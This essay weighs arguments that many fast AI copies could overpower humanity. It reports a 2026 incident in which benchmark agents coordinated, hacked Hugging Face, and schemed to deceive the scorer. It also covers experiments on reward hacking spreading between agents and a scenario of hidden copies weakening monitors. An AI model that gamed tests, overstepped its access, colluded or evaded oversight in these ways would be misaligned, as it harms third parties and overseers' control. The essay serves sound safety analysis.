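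Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and over a hundred times the American armed forces, including reserves. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. Together they might build an economy at least as big as the human one. He compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

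The obvious defence is to switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects them to behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, as a population may do before a revolution. They would act once they had somewhere they could run safely. He suggests, though he calls the details speculative, that they might get this by recruiting people through promises, threats or deceit, or by misleading a company about what its own computers were doing.

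He also thinks that limiting the number of AI systems would not remove the danger, since one escaped copy could earn money, rent computers and multiply. This version is harder to believe of current models, because the copy would have to stay hidden and solvent for months, while the best public models of 2026 have time horizons of at most 27 hours.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from a small lead

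Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to think better than people as well as faster, and they argue that a modest lead could be enough to dominate them. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that groups of people have often used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups, although their brains were much the same. Small advantages can also compound quickly, because a side that plans slightly better wins resources it can use to extend its lead.

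Their example of the Spanish conquistadors supports this only in part. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with steel weapons, horses and ships, but he also had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox had already killed much of the city's population. The steel and ships came from centuries of work by a whole civilisation. The conquest does show that a small force can beat a much larger one if it has better technology and can exploit its opponents' rivalries. Cortés's alliances also support Karnofsky's point that an attacker can recruit people from the other side.

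Some introductions combine the arguments from numbers and from quality. AISafety.info describes an advanced AI as a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses, "moving with perfect coordination and sharing information instantly". Such a hive would be very hard to resist, but the description assumes superhuman intelligence, great numbers and perfect cooperation together.

### What else has to be true

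Both arguments need more than the six premises about speed, copying and growth. The table shows how each deals with four further ones.

| Further premise | Karnofsky | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems have goals that conflict with ours | Assumed for the sake of argument | Argued for elsewhere in their book |
| Copies cooperate with one another | Essential, because no single copy is superhuman | Useful, but one superior system might manage alone |
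| They gain access to money, computers and machinery | People grant much of it because AI labour is profitable | A sufficiently clever system finds a way |
| Nobody has a comparable defence | The defenders' AI systems join the attack | The defenders are less capable |

The scenario does not support the premise about goals, since copying a model copies its goals whether they are good or bad. The usual argument for a conflict is that developers reward behaviour and can't directly check what goals this produces. More money, more computing power and protection from being switched off would help with almost any goal, so an AI could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. This reasoning applies as much to one slow AI as to a million fast ones. Copying does make a bad result worse, because every instance shares any flaw in the weights, whereas a company that hires one dishonest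 employee still has its honest ones.

### Whether copies would cooperate

Two copies with the same weights don't necessarily pursue the same aim. If the buyer and the seller of a house both use the same model to negotiate, one copy tries to lower the price while the other tries to raise it. Copies can conflict even over an aim they share, if the aim refers to whoever holds it. For example, two copies that each aim to be the last one running are rivals. Copies that share the aim of getting a disease cured are allies, because either one's success achieves the aim for both.

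Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gave an early argument that copies would become allies. He defined a superorganism as a group of related brain emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims. An owner could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, run a copy on a short task, delete the copy, and start again from the save. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over, but it requires emulations that accept deletion. The owner could also test copies' loyalty in staged situations, make any number of copies from a saved state that passed, and replace them before experience changed their values.

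Competition would then favour superorganisms, because they could outbid other emulations for computing power. Shulman also imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but the attacker loses 90 percent of its population. This would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism would treat it as routine deletion and make more copies afterwards. In a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to AI software in general.

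Operators of language models already do part of what Shulman described. They start every instance from the same weights and end it when the work is done, without needing its consent. The result need not be hostile to people. Shulman suggested that superorganisms could police treaties, using inspectors whom their governments regularly reset so that they couldn't take secrets home. But he also warned that a permanent dictatorship could have a loyal copy watch each resident. An owner with bad goals could cause that catastrophe even if the copies' goals didn't conflict with the owner's.

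The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced, arguing in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that agreement gets harder as groups grow. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also diverge too much to be merged again, while a group that keeps resetting to one version loses much of what its members learn. It would therefore be hard to maintain a population that was both very experienced and perfectly uniform. Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains from cooperation without requiring devotion to the group. He accepted that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to work together.

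Eric Drexler questions whether there would be a population of agents with common aims. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects to treating advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. He expects a growing collection of services, each built for particular tasks, including AI research itself. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which would capture subtleties that even native speakers miss. It could be better than every human translator without having any plans beyond the text it was translating. Drexler restated the idea for language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, where general intelligence is a property of the whole system of services. He also argues that collusion between such systems would be fragile, and that developers could easily keep it so.

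AI products in 2026 fit this picture only partly. Companies sell AI as services, and most instances work on a limited task and then stop. But the same set of weights often handles translation, programming and customer support, so services that seem separate to users may share the same flaws. Developers also sell agents that work for hours with little supervision. Researchers can now observe whether collusion between them is fragile.

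### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and intended each to work alone. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as instructed. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets have this flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

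The agents were trying to pass the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they took only four hours to find a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they started several projects to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

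Besides trading tips, the agents coordinated their work. One agent handed its research to a successor with a larger budget, which then gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents passed work on to others, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received tasks that originated with that successor. The agents agreed on ways to claim, pause or veto a job. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

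Some agents also took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on the test, because the results would help the others. When one hesitated, another pressed it to keep its promise. This looks a lot like Shulman's superorganism, but there are simpler explanations. Several of the agents that volunteered thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, and the agents may have treated requests from one another as instructions.

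The agents did not need identical weights either. About 95 percent of those involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. A common problem and a place to discuss it seem to have been enough for instances of both models to join in.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy, but the agents in METR's report seem less orderly. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

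More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account, and the agent that proposed the plan accepted the veto. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

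These findings are strong evidence that current agents can organise themselves in large numbers without anyone asking them to. These agents had a common task, unlike MoltBook's agents, who mostly ignored one another's posts. The findings provide much less evidence about lasting aims. METR found few signs that the agents meant to deceive people, although some altered small parts of the records of their own actions while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and their origins in training.

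Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, is more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the systems that monitor it and gradually gain control of the company's research. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's AI.

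Cotra's percentage is an impression, not a measurement, and the part of the scenario that hasn't happened includes the hardest premise to establish. An agent that wants to pass a test has no obvious reason to keep a secret organisation going after the test ends. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be stealthy or to plan for the long term, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Her concern about persistence is supported by what happened after July 13, when a later set of agents found the message board and took up the earlier agents' methods, so the organisation's knowledge outlasted most of its members.

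### Cheating that spreads, and agents that object

Nobody can tell which conditions mattered most for the Hugging Face agents, because they were not part of an experiment on cooperation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that varied the conditions one at a time. The agents in these experiments received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

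When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The weights were the same in each case, so identical copies can behave very differently depending on what they have just read. This makes it risky to use tests of one copy to predict how a million would act.

The habit was less durable than one might expect from these figures. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Vaid also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases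 where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. With one cheater in a team and no verdict on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Paglieri and colleagues saw something similar in their 2026 study of cheating and whistleblowing in groups of research agents. As Vaid describes it, some agents reported a cheat to the group but could not stop it from spreading.

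This kind of imitation is weaker coordination than Karnofsky's argument requires. Each agent copied a method that suited its own task, without having to trust another agent or wait for a signal. Still, the imitation shows that a population of agents could drift into misconduct without a plan or a leader. The agents who objected are evidence against the hive that AISafety.info describes. Their objections also suggest that giving honest agents a way to stop the others would be a practical defence.

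### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that great intelligence brings great power. They divide intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change the world around it). They argue that people's power over nature comes more from tools and technology than from raw intelligence, since human brains were much the same long before cities or engines existed. A brilliant AI with no money, machinery or permission to act would have little power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work.

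Narayanan and Kapoor list forms of control that don't rely on giving AI the right goals, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the rule that a system gets only the access its job requires. Under this rule, an AI that schedules hospital appointments could not change prescriptions, however clever it was.

Karnofsky argues that people will give AI systems the access themselves, because AI that can act is worth more than AI that can only advise. He expects companies to use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons. AI systems could also get access by persuading people to help them, though studies have so far found AI only moderately more persuasive than ordinary people.

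The July incident gives some support to each side. The agents obtained access to Hugging Face's systems though nobody had given it to them, so permission is a weaker barrier than it seems. But when Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, METR found agents noting that their access no longer worked and waiting or telling the others. The agents' organisation also depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, and by then most of them had stopped running, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something external ended their runs, but they don't know what.

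Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction therefore identifies what an attacker would need, but it doesn't show that an attacker couldn't get it. Finding security flaws is itself a capability, and AI is becoming very good at it. The danger depends on whether people fix flaws and limit access faster than AI systems learn to get around these defenses.

### Defenders with copies of their own

Another objection is that defenders would have AI too. Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to lead both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity to use far more of it. If each side can run a thousand times as many copies, neither gains an advantage from the increase alone.

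Karnofsky thinks this balance of power fails if AI systems on every side share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to work together. The important comparison would then be between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of people. His reply is sound if one accepts the premise, but it makes the argument depend even more on cooperation, because the defenders' AI systems would have to betray the people they work for and join systems with different instructions and perhaps different weights.

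Vaid's experiments include a small test of this. Another instance of the model that wrote the code reviewed it and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing weights with the cheaters did not make it lenient. The reviews were less useful as a deterrent. Of 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. METR had more mixed results with GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators didn't catch it lying about the attack, in which other instances of it had taken part, but it often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

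Equal numbers also don't guarantee an equal contest. A defender has to protect every system because an attacker may need only one weak point, and a defence is useless if nobody knows when to use it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. But defenders start with nearly all the computers, money and legal authority, and can inspect and repair their systems before an attacker reaches them.

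### The argument without the millions

Neither argument depends on AI being a million times faster or more intelligent than a person. Suppose an organisation needs two days to notice an intrusion and respond, about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. In that time, an attacker working at ten times human speed gets 20 days of thinking done, and one at a million times human speed gets about 5,500 years. The extra millennia make no difference if 20 days is enough to succeed, and they may not help much if the plan has to wait for a factory to build something.

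Numbers matter more to Karnofsky, but his argument works with far fewer copies than he assumed. The lower estimate of 3 million copies, from Cotra's central figures, would still outnumber the entire American armed forces, though it is only one copy for every 2,700 people on Earth. A population that small couldn't overpower humanity by numbers alone. It would first have to grow, find powerful human allies or gain control of important systems, and each of these would give people more time and more chances to stop it.

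Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends even less on the large figures, because a single system reliably better than people at strategy and invention might be enough. They must show that such a system would have harmful aims and could turn its better plans into physical power before anyone stopped it. Raising its speed from ten times to a million times the human rate would shorten the planning but wouldn't make its aims more likely to be harmful.
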